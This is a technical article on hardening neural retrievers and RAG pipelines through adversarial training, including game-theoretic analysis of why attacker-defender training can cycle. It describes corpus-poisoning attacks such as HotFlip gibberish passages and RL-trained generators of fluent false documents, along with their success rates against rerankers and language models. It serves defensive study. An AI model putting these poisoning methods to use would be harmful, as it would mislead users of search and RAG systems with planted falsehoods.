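# Adversarial training of retrieval systems against an online attacker, and its stability

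## Retrieval, poisoned documents and the attacker–defender training loop

A retrieval system searches a large collection of documents and returns the few that best match a query. Web search is the familiar example. A newer one is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model uses the retrieved documents to answer the user's question. In both cases, anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to get it into the results. Adversarial training is one way to harden the system. An attacker, usually a program that the developers run, keeps making documents that the current model ranks too high, and after each batch the developers adjust the model to rank them lower. The method was developed in image classification, and researchers have since applied it to search rankers, recommenders and several kinds of retriever, sometimes for security and sometimes only to make ordinary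 results more relevant.

### How a query becomes a top-k

Most neural search runs in two stages, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. The first narrows millions of documents to a small set of candidates, and the second ranks them.

The first stage normally relies on a dual encoder. A neural network $E$ turns the query $q$ into a vector, turns each document $d$ into another vector without looking at the query, and scores the pair by their similarity:

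$$s(q,d) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q), E(d)\big)$$

Here sim is either the cosine of the angle between the vectors or their dot product. Because a document's vector does not depend on the query, the operator can compute all the document vectors in advance and store them in an index. At search time, only the query passes through the network. The $k$ documents with the highest scores form the top-k.

A reranker then scores the candidates one at a time. It is usually a cross-encoder, a network that reads the query and the document together and outputs one score. This lets it compare the two word by word, but the system cannot compute its scores before the query arrives, so it is too slow to run on the whole collection. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence in a RAG system: the operator cuts documents into chunks, the dual encoder fetches the top-k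 chunks, the reranker keeps the best few, and the language model answers from those. Users rarely look past the first results, and the language model never receives the rest. The survey therefore defines a system as robust if a ranking metric computed over only the top-k results changes by no more than a chosen threshold when the test data contain adversarial examples.

Dual encoders get their scores from contrastive training. Each training example pairs a query with a relevant document $d^+$ and a set $\mathcal{N}$ of negatives, documents that ought to score lower. The common loss is InfoNCE, which Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *DSPrompt*, a defence for retrievers of images and text, write as

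$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q,d^+)/\tau) + \sum_{d \in \mathcal{N}} \exp(s(q,d)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the relevant document's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The temperature $\tau$, a small positive number, controls how strongly differences in score affect this share.

As an invented example, let $\tau$ be 0.05, and let the relevant document score 0.80, one negative 0.70 and another 0.30. The relevant document's share is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. The gradient pushes each negative's score down in proportion to its share, so the push on the negative at 0.70 is about 3,000 times as strong as the push on the one at 0.30. The model therefore learns almost entirely from hard negatives, which score almost as high as the relevant document or higher. If an attacker adds a poison, a document made or altered to rank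 high without deserving it, and it scores 0.85, the loss rises to 1.35 and the poison's share is about 70%. An attacker who makes such documents on demand therefore supplies the trainer with very hard negatives.

### What an attacker can do, and with what access

The most studied attack injects a new document. *VerTox* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the powers of an ordinary web user, who can type queries, read the results and publish a page that the search engine will later index, but cannot change existing pages or the search software. Other attacks alter an existing document, for instance by swapping a few influential words for synonyms or, if the document contains images, by changing pixels. To keep the change to an image invisible, researchers impose a perturbation budget, most often a limit $\epsilon$ on how much any single pixel may change, written $\|\delta\|_\infty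 \le \epsilon$ for a change $\delta$. Text has no equally natural budget because a word, unlike a pixel value, can't be changed by a small amount, so researchers usually cap the number of changed words or injected documents instead.

The attacker's access matters as much as the kind of change. A white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only results or scores, or nothing at all, and may prepare poisoned documents on another model in the hope that they transfer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) lists what 13 published attacks require. Six need the retriever's parameters, one needs the contents of the database, and none needs access to the language model. Ten need to know the target queries in advance, which is often the least realistic of these assumptions.

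The standard white-box attack on text is HotFlip. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas, 2025) tests a version in which the attacker starts with a random passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). In each round, the attacker picks one position and uses the gradient to estimate roughly which replacement tokens would bring the passage closer to a cluster of queries. The attacker then tries the 100 most promising tokens and keeps the best one if it improves the similarity. After up to 5,000 rounds, the passage is gibberish, but its vector lies near those of many queries.

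### How often attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas define as the percentage of test queries for which at least one poisoned document appears in the top-k results. Other researchers use the same name for different measures, which accounts for much of the spread in the published figures.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, ran white-box HotFlip against eight retrievers. They injected 50 poisons into collections of millions of documents and checked the top 20 for queries that the attack had not seen. These are the success rates in per cent, on three question sets:

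| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Contriever, the weakest, scores documents by dot product, which grows with the length of the document's vector, so an attacker can raise a poisoned document's score by making its vector longer. The newer retrievers in the lower rows, built from large language models, resist the attack much better. GTE does best, but nobody outside its developers knows why, because its training details are not public. For every pair of models, poisoned documents made for one retriever succeeded against the other in under 1% of cases.

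It would be easy to conclude from this table that newer retrievers have nearly solved the problem, but a low rate against HotFlip is a fact about HotFlip as well as about the retriever. Huang and colleagues attacked in a different way. They trained small language models, by reinforcement learning, to write a fluent document that outranks the best genuine one and contradicts its facts. The training used only one proxy retriever. Against five other rankers, one of them a reranker and one a commercial embedding model from Cohere, the best generator's single document took first place for 68% to 89% of queries, averaged over eight datasets. HotFlip poisons took first place in 1% or less. Even an off-the-shelf language model, simply prompted to write such a document, managed 49% to 66%. (The headline success rates of 98% to 100% in the white-box setting use a softer criterion, that the poison outranks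 the lowest-ranked relevant document.)

The *VerTox* attacker does have an advantage, because it writes a separate document for each query and can see both the query and its best genuine answer. *TROPT* (2026) reports a test closer to the HotFlip setting, in which poisoned documents were optimised on 61 queries about Harry Potter and inserted into a collection of 8 million passages. On the two models attacked, at least one poisoned document reached the top 10 for 72% to 76% of 62 other Harry Potter queries.

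An attacker who wants to change an answer needs to do more than get a document into the first stage's top-k. Nie and colleagues measured how often the language model gave the attacker's answer. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the rate for an older attack, PoisonedRAG, fell from 88% to 13% when they added chunking and a reranker. The rate for their own attack, which they optimised against a stand-in reranker and several chunk sizes, stayed at 92%. Leaving the reranker out of that optimisation cut the rate to 56%. A second stage therefore protects mainly against attackers who haven't prepared for it.

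Attack success rates also fall under other conditions. Zhang and colleagues found that targeted attacks changed the answer in 51% to 100% of cases on five standard datasets, but in 0% to 44% after the researchers added many more correct texts to each collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the system retrieves the poison and the poison is stealthy, and by that standard 3 of 50 attacks on one collection succeeded. Defenders fare worse with images. In *DSPrompt*, Liu and colleagues report that attacks on undefended image-and-text systems succeeded end to end in 60% to 87% of cases.

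HotFlip's gibberish and *VerTox*'s fluent false documents also call for different remedies. HotFlip poisons and altered images score high because the encoder is oversensitive to meaningless features, and training can reduce that sensitivity. A *VerTox* document is false, but it scores high largely because it is about the query, and query–document similarity doesn't measure truth. Adversarial training of the retriever therefore looks far better suited to HotFlip poisons and altered images.

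### The min-max objective

Adversarial training states the defender's aim as two nested problems. Let $\theta$ stand for the defender's parameters and $\mathcal{A}(q)$ for the set of documents that the attacker may make for query $q$. The defender looks for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(q,d^+)}\Big[\max_{\tilde d \,\in\, \mathcal{A}(q)} \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, q, d^+, \tilde d)\Big]$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the permitted document with the highest loss for a given query and the current model. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training queries. InfoNCE simplifies the inner problem. If the query and the genuine documents stay fixed, the loss rises whenever the poisoned document's score rises, so the attacker only has to make that document as similar to the query as possible.

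The defender's protection depends on which documents $\mathcal{A}(q)$ contains. A defender who actually reached a low minimum would be safe, on average over queries, against every document in the set, but would have no guarantee against documents outside it.

For images, the standard way to attack the inner problem is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite the name, climbs here. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) gives the same formulation for CLIP, a widely used model that places images and texts in one vector space: maximise the loss over all changes within the budget, by repeated updates of $\delta$. One update with step size $\alpha$ is

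$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta}\, s_\theta(q, \tilde d_\delta))\big)$$

The sign keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. This makes sense under a per-pixel budget, because each pixel has its own limit and a small gradient is no reason to change a pixel by less than that limit allows. Clipping brings any pixel that exceeds its limit back within it. With a budget of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image) and a step of 0.005, twenty steps cover a distance of 0.1, enough for a pixel to move from one end of its allowed range to the other.

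One round of training goes as follows.

1. The trainer draws a batch of queries, each with its relevant document, and freezes the defender's parameters.
2. For each query the attacker takes a base image and sets $\delta$ to zero or to small random values.
3. The attacker encodes the altered document, computes the gradient of its similarity to the query with respect to the pixels, steps along the sign, clips, and repeats this 20 times.
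4. The trainer freezes the finished poisons and adds them to the negatives in the InfoNCE loss.
5. The trainer computes the gradient of that loss with respect to $\theta$ and updates the defender once. The next batch meets a slightly different model, and the attacker starts again.

Step 5 treats the poison as a constant, although a different $\theta$ would have produced a different poison. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the attacker has found the unique global maximum, because the gradient there is the gradient of the worst-case loss. PGD stops after 20 steps and may not have reached that maximum, so the defender trains against a good attack but not necessarily the worst one.

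Ordinary training needs one gradient computation per batch. A 20-step attacker adds 20 more, each a full forward and backward pass through the encoder, for a total of 21. The actual slowdown depends on how many poisoned documents the attacker makes per query, because the extra passes process only those documents and not the rest of the batch.

### Static and online attackers

Making the poisoned documents once, before training, and reusing them reduces computation. Over ten passes through the data, ordinary training takes 10 gradient computations per example. A static attacker raises that to 30, because its 20 attack steps run only once. An online attacker raises it to 210, because it starts again against the current model on every pass.

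For text, generating new attacks for each defender update can be prohibitively slow. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas needed about four hours on one graphics processor to make a single HotFlip passage, and a faster version of the search reduced this to 15 minutes. Even then, making 32 new passages for one defender update would take eight hours of processor time. A trained generator writes a document in about a second, but without continued retraining it becomes a static attacker, even if it can produce many different attacks.

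The extra money spent on an online attacker pays for poisons that target the current encoder. A static poison targets the encoder as it was before training. After a few hundred updates, the defender may have learned to demote only those documents and others that resemble them, and the training loss will be low. An attacker who then optimises against the updated encoder may find it as vulnerable as before. In a 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues, poisons had near-zero transfer between retrievers, which suggests that a poison can fit one encoder very closely, though they compared separate models and not successive versions of one. Liu and colleagues say they regenerate the poisons at every step in *DSPrompt* because of this risk of overfitting.

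The online attacker is also harder to train against, and not only because it is more expensive. With a fixed set of poisoned documents, a falling loss means that the defender is handling them better. When the attacker is also learning, the loss may also fall because the attacker has got worse, or rise because the attacker has improved faster than the defender, so developers lose their simplest measure of progress. Each update to one side also changes the problem that the other is being trained to solve.

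The first question about any such training is therefore whether it converges. If the attacker and the retriever each respond to the other's last move, they can cycle through earlier states instead of settling. The retriever's strength would then depend on when training happened to stop.

A defender can also suffer from attack overfitting, where it resists the attack it trained on but remains vulnerable to others. Training against an online attacker makes the defender less likely to memorise particular poisoned documents, but the attacker still uses one search method within one set $\mathcal{A}(q)$. Only tests with other attack methods can expose the overfitting, especially adaptive attacks, which the tester designs or optimises against the finished defence.

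The diversity of the top-k results gets less attention, but adversarial training may reduce it. Poisoned documents are placed close to the query in vector space so that they will be retrieved, and relevant documents lie there too. A defender that demotes whatever resembles a poison may also demote some relevant documents, or keep only near-copies of the safest one, even as the attack success rate falls. In a RAG system, this could also weaken the defence. The attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested lost most of their effectiveness when the collection offered many correct texts, so a retriever that drops those texts would lose some of that protection.

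## A game small enough to solve by hand: why alternating updates can cycle

Two players who keep adjusting to each other can fail to settle even when each of them controls a single number. Let the defender choose $x$ and the attacker choose $y$, with the loss

$$f(x,y) = xy$$

which the defender wants low and the attacker wants high. One can read $x$ as the weight that a ranker gives to some meaningless feature of a document, and $y$ as the amount of that feature the attacker adds, so that $xy$ is the poison's extra score. While the weight is positive, the attacker adds more of the feature, which gives the defender a reason to lower the weight. Once the weight is negative, the attacker takes the feature out again. Only at $x = 0$, $y = 0$ does neither player gain by changing its own number alone, and game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium. It is also what the defender ought to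 learn, since a ranker with $x = 0$ ignores the feature.

### Three ways to take a step

The slope of $f$ is $y$ in the $x$ direction and $x$ in the $y$ direction. If both players take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, the new values are

$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

Squaring and adding gives $x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2 + y^2)$, so every step takes the pair further from the solution, however small $\eta$ is. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain this geometrically. The gradients are tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so a straight step along them always ends outside the circle.

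In alternating play, the attacker sees the defender's new value before moving, so $y' = y + \eta x'$. Written as a matrix, one full round is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\eta \\ \eta & 1-\eta^2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^2 = 1$, so each round preserves area. The quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ also stays constant. For any step size $\eta$ below 2, this keeps the players on a fixed ellipse, which is close to a circle when $\eta$ is small, and they move around it forever.

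The extragradient method adds a look ahead. Both players compute a trial step, measure the slopes at the trial point, and then take the real step from where they originally stood:

$$x' = x - \eta(y + \eta x), \qquad y' = y + \eta(x - \eta y)$$

Now the squared distance shrinks by a factor of $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$ per step, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show for any $\eta$ below 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $(1, 0)$, the three rules give:

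| Steps taken | Simultaneous | Alternating | Extragradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.000, 0.100) | (1.000, 0.100) | (0.990, 0.100) |
| 2 | (0.990, 0.200) | (0.990, 0.199) | (0.970, 0.198) |
| 3 | (0.970, 0.299) | (0.970, 0.296) | (0.941, 0.293) |
| 63 (about one turn) | (1.368, −0.006) | (1.001, 0.019) | (0.730, 0.043) |
| Distance from (0, 0) after 630 | 23.0 | 1.01 | 0.04 |

The first three steps look almost the same under all the rules, so a developer could not tell them apart from a short training run. After ten turns, the simultaneous players are 23 times as far from the solution as at the start, while the alternating players are back where they began. Under alternating play, the loss would oscillate between roughly −0.5 and 0.5.

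Extragradient computes two gradients per update, which adds to the work when the attacker already multiplies it. Gidel and colleagues also give a version that needs less computation because it reuses the previous look-ahead gradient. Another option is momentum, which adds a fraction of the last step to the next one, but in this game the fraction has to be negative. According to *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018), no combination of step size and momentum makes simultaneous steps converge on a bilinear game such as $xy$. Alternating steps converge with a suitable negative momentum and diverge with ordinary positive momentum.

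Although the alternating players cycle, their average position over time tends to $(0, 0)$. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, prove the same for games in which each player spreads probability over a finite list of options, provided that some equilibrium uses every option. After $T$ rounds the average is within order $1/T$ of equilibrium, measured by how much the players could still gain from their best replies. In $xy$ the score is proportional to the weight, so an average weight gives an average score. A neural network's output is not proportional to its weights, so this guarantee does not extend to averaging the weights of two networks.

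The training loop with a 20-step attacker does not exactly match any of the three rules, because the attacker searches afresh before every defender update. Suppose that $y$ must stay between −1 and 1 and that the attacker always finds the best value. It picks 1 when $x$ is positive and −1 when $x$ is negative, so the defender in effect faces the loss $|x|$, which has an ordinary minimum at zero. Starting from $x = 0.95$, the defender moves down by 0.1 per step until it reaches 0.05, then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05. A smaller step size makes this oscillation smaller. Training can therefore settle when a thorough attacker faces a slow defender, even though two equally slow players would cycle. The risk of cycling returns if the attacker is itself a model that learns gradually, like a trained document generator, or if the defender trains to completion on each batch of poisons before the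 attacker moves again.

### A ranking game with two attacks

Complete retraining is easiest to follow in a game with few moves. An attacker can either inject gibberish passages or swap synonyms in an existing page, and the defender's model has the capacity to suppress only one of these attacks. In this example, with invented numbers, an attack succeeds with probability 0.1 if the model suppresses it and 0.8 if it doesn't.

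| | Model suppresses gibberish | Model suppresses synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker injects gibberish | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Attacker swaps synonyms | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Suppose the model suppresses gibberish. The attacker switches to synonyms and succeeds 80% of the time. The developers retrain on the new poisons, and success drops to 10%. The attacker goes back to gibberish, which the retrained model no longer suppresses, and success returns to 80%. Retraining once more restores the original model. Each side made the best reply to the other's last move, yet the two have cycled through all four cells without improving.

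Randomising ends the cycle. If the defender suppresses gibberish with probability $p$ and synonym swaps otherwise, gibberish succeeds with probability $0.8 - 0.7p$ and synonym swaps with probability $0.1 + 0.7p$. Both equal 0.45 at $p = 0.5$. Any other $p$ raises the success rate of one attack. At $p = 0.6$, for example, synonym swaps succeed 52% of the time. An even mixture is therefore the defender's best protection, and together with an even mixture of attacks it is a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists call a random choice among moves a mixed strategy and a single fixed move a pure one. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game in which one player's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium if both players may mix.

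The attacker's success rate averaged over the cycle is also 45%, which could mislead a developer who averages over training. Once training stops, users get one fixed model, and an attacker who adapts to it succeeds 80% of the time.

### Replaying old attacks and keeping old models

In fictitious play, each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest. A developer can approximate the defender's side by storing all the old poisons and training the next model on all of them. In the ranking game, suppose the attacker starts with gibberish, the defender starts by suppressing it, and an indifferent player repeats its last move. The defender then suppresses gibberish for 3 rounds, synonym swaps for the next 10 and gibberish for the next 18. The switching never stops, but the periods lengthen and the overall share of each move approaches one half. Against a model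 drawn at random from all those trained so far, the better attack succeeds 80% of the time after 3 rounds, 64% after 13 and 57% after 31, and the rate approaches 45%.

Only the mixture of models provides this protection. The newest model alone suppresses a single style, and an attacker who knows which style that is will succeed 80% of the time. A developer who wants the mixture has to keep several models and pick one at random for each query. With dual encoders, this takes much more storage and computation, because each encoder needs its own index of the whole document collection.

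Replay is more useful when the model has spare capacity. Suppose a third defence holds both styles to 0.2, slightly worse than the 0.1 a specialised defence achieves against its own style. The broad defence beats the even mixture without randomising. But a developer who trains only on the latest poisons will never choose it, because the specialised defence scores better on those, so the cycle continues. Training on the store selects the broad defence once each style makes up more than one seventh of the stored poisons. If the network is so small that its best joint defence lets both styles through 60% of the time, keeping several specialised models is again better.

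Mixing also assumes that the attacker must commit to one style, but search engines accept more than one document. If the attacker injects a gibberish passage and also alters a page, and the two succeed independently, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.82$ whichever specialised model is in use. The even mixture also gives 0.82, so only a model that resists both styles does better. The case for random mixtures is therefore weaker in retrieval than in image classification, where the attacker has to put all its changes into one picture.

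For classifiers, the case for randomising is fairly strong. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that when the attacker avoids unnecessary changes to the input, no pure equilibrium exists and a randomised classifier can outperform any fixed one in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) reports that approximate equilibria always exist if both attacker and classifier may randomise, and it trains finite mixtures of classifiers.

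Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge in every finite zero-sum game, but the guaranteed rate slows as the number of attacks and defences grows. With $m$ attacks and $n$ defences, the classical analysis bounds the remaining gap after $t$ rounds by a multiple of $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$. For the two-by-two game this is $t^{-1/2}$, about the rate in the figures above. For ten attacks and ten defences it is $t^{-1/18}$, so halving the bound takes $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds.

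Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play always converges at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructs a ten-by-ten game in which the gap shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$, whatever rule the players use to break ties. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even in games without ties. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) shows that convergence can also be slow when the players take turns. The total regret of alternating fictitious play, meaning its shortfall against the best fixed move in hindsight, can grow as fast as $\sqrt{T}$, which leaves an average shortfall of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. These worst cases rule out a general guarantee that a few dozen rounds of replay will suffice, though a particular game may converge much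 sooner.

### What theorems exist for learned models

The closest result to a proof that adversarial training can cycle is for linear classifiers. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, by a weighted sum of their features. The attacker may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$. A feature whose mean is $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other is non-robust if $|\mu| \le \epsilon$, because the attacker can then push its mean to or across the boundary between the classes.

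With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the attacker responds to a positive weight on the feature by shifting the mean for class +1 from 0.01 to −0.01. A model trained to completion on the shifted data learns a negative weight. The attacker then reverses direction, the mean becomes 0.03, and the next model learns a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on every non-robust feature must change sign or fall to zero each round. They also prove that the weights as a whole never converge if there are enough non-robust features, their means are below $\epsilon/2$, their variances are bounded and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. This is the same cycling as in the $xy$ game, except that each player jumps to its best response instead of taking a small step.

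A pure equilibrium still exists. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, the attacker shifts the non-robust features just far enough to make their means zero, instead of pushing each feature as far as the budget allows, as it usually does. The non-robust features then carry no information, so the defender has no reason to give them positive or negative weight.

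Their experiments compare alternating training with direct minimisation, which expresses the worst-case shift as a formula in the weights and minimises the resulting loss. On synthetic data with one robust feature that is right 70% of the time and 2,000 weak features, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean inputs but 0% under attack. Direct minimisation reached 70% on both. On handwritten zeros and ones, with an attack budget of a quarter of the brightness range, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for direct minimisation.

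They also found that the gap disappeared when the defender took only one gradient step per round. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 points of accuracy under attack, and with three it lost almost 20. We would expect this from the $|x|$ example, because a defender who moves only slightly before the attacker recomputes is close to minimising the worst-case loss.

A neural retriever meets few of the theorem's conditions. Its scores are not linear in the input, its features are not independent given the label, and one gradient step per batch is far from a best reply. The condition it most plausibly meets is having many weak features that an attacker can reverse. The result is therefore a warning about one training schedule, in which developers generate a large batch of poisons, retrain until the loss is low, and repeat. HotFlip is slow, which pushes developers towards this schedule.

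For networks in general, most known results concern how hard an equilibrium is to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, study local equilibria, which are pairs of positions from which neither player can gain more than a small amount by a small move. A full equilibrium may not exist. In the game $(x-y)^2$ with both numbers between 0 and 1, for example, the minimiser does best by matching the maximiser, who does best by moving away. A local equilibrium always exists for a smooth loss if the moves are kept small enough, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Daskalakis and colleagues also prove, without any unproven assumption, that a method which can only query the loss and its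 gradient may need a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ordinary minimisation is far easier, since gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

Their proof needs constraints that make one player's permitted moves depend on the other's position. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that even a bilinear loss is hard under such constraints. Retrieval doesn't have them, because the attacker's budget doesn't depend on the defender's weights. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that min-max optimisation is PPAD-hard even when each variable has its own fixed range. They attribute the difference from minimisation to the lack of a potential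 function, a single quantity that improves with every step, and connect this lack with the tendency of min-max algorithms to cycle.

The hardness theorem covers an image attack on a smooth encoder, because the loss is continuous and the two players have separate constraints. But hardness theorems concern worst-case loss functions, and nobody has shown that retrieval losses resemble these. The theorem does not cover a text attacker, because tokens are discrete and there are no small moves with which to define a local equilibrium. Finding an exact best reply is still infeasible for text, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives about $10^{224}$ passages of 50 tokens. The guarantees for fictitious play assume exact replies, so they do not carry over to an attacker like HotFlip.

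One encouraging theorem for networks, from *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025), is that alternating gradient steps reach an equilibrium exponentially fast, with high probability, in hidden convex-concave games. The loss in such a game is complicated as a function of the network weights, but as a function of the network outputs it is strongly convex for the minimiser, which gives it a single bowl-shaped minimum, and strongly concave for the maximiser, which gives it a single peak. The theorem assumes that the game has an equilibrium, that the outputs interact only through a bilinear term, and that each player has its own two-layer network with smooth activations and random Gaussian starting weights. The networks must also be very wide, with a width that grows as $n^3/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the input dimension. For 10,000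 examples and 768 inputs, that is on the order of a billion hidden units if the constants in the formula are taken to be 1.

Current retrievers are deep and far narrower than that. Developers also usually fine-tune them from a pretrained model, so the Gaussian initialisation doesn't fit them well. The structure of the loss is a more basic obstacle, because the theorem needs the players to have separate networks and the poison passes through the defender's own encoder. The theorem also needs the attacker's side to be concave, but InfoNCE is convex in the poison's score. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove a companion result for players who optimise inputs to fixed networks, which is closer to an attack. That result assumes networks with random weights and a loss that includes a penalty to keep their outputs small.

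## Image classifiers: overfitting to the training data and to the training attack

For deep networks, researchers have had to rely mostly on experiments. The clearest ones come from image classification, where researchers share datasets, perturbation budgets and attacks, so they can compare results across years, and where a small classifier takes minutes to train. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack, and robust error is the remainder.

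An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and classifies each image separately. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the trainer knows the correct label, and an attack on one image doesn't affect how the others are classified. In retrieval, by contrast, documents compete for k places, so demoting one promotes another. Classifier experiments can therefore show whether a network overfits to its training data or its training attack, but they can't measure the diversity of the top k results.

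### Overfitting to the training data

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers against PGD and kept measuring robust error on test images. On CIFAR-10 they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of the defender's updates, after 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Robust error briefly fell to 43.2%. After that, the loss under attack kept falling on the training images while robust error on the test images rose, reaching 51.4% by the end. This is robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

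| Dataset | Budget per pixel | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

PGD is an online attacker that computes new perturbations at every training step, but the classifiers still overfitted to the photographs, which stayed the same. A retriever could overfit in the same way, learning to demote new poisons for its training queries while getting worse at demoting them for unseen queries.

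Early stopping was the most effective single remedy. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the version of the model that did best on them. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. Early stopping also led them to reassess several years of apparent progress. With the same architecture and test attack, plain PGD training stopped early reached 42.3%, lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a clear advance over PGD training. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%.

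They did not find the cause. Smoother learning-rate schedules only made the curves smoother. Larger networks had a lower best error but still overfitted. Penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, early stopping reduced robust error to 40.2%.

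In principle, early stopping would carry over easily to retrieval, with held-out queries in place of held-out images. But checking for overfitting would be slow for text, because HotFlip takes a long time to generate poisons and the developer would need a new set for every version of the model checked.

### Overfitting to a one-step attack

The attacker accounts for most of the computation, so developers have a reason to shorten its search. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reduces the search to a single step of the full budget along the sign of the gradient. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM and tested them against PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts. Step sizes are in units of 1/255.

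| Attack used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| One step of 8 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Adding just a random start turns a useless defence into one almost as effective as seven-step PGD, and training takes about 12 minutes instead of 69. However, the defence becomes useless again if the step is too large.

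Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Unlike robust overfitting, it happens within a couple of epochs and affects the training images too, so the model has overfitted to the attack rather than the data. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy under PGD collapsed around epoch 13 while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, suddenly rose. A developer who measured only accuracy under FGSM would have thought that the defence had improved.

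Wong and colleagues suggest that the training examples are too alike. Starting from the original image, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly +8 or −8, and the network learns to resist only those values. A step of 16 has the same effect even from a random start, because it moves every pixel to the limit or past it, and clipping then sets the change to exactly the limit. With a step of 8, only about half the pixels reach the limit. When they ran PGD on a model that had failed, the successful perturbations tended to lie between zero and the limit, as this explanation predicts.

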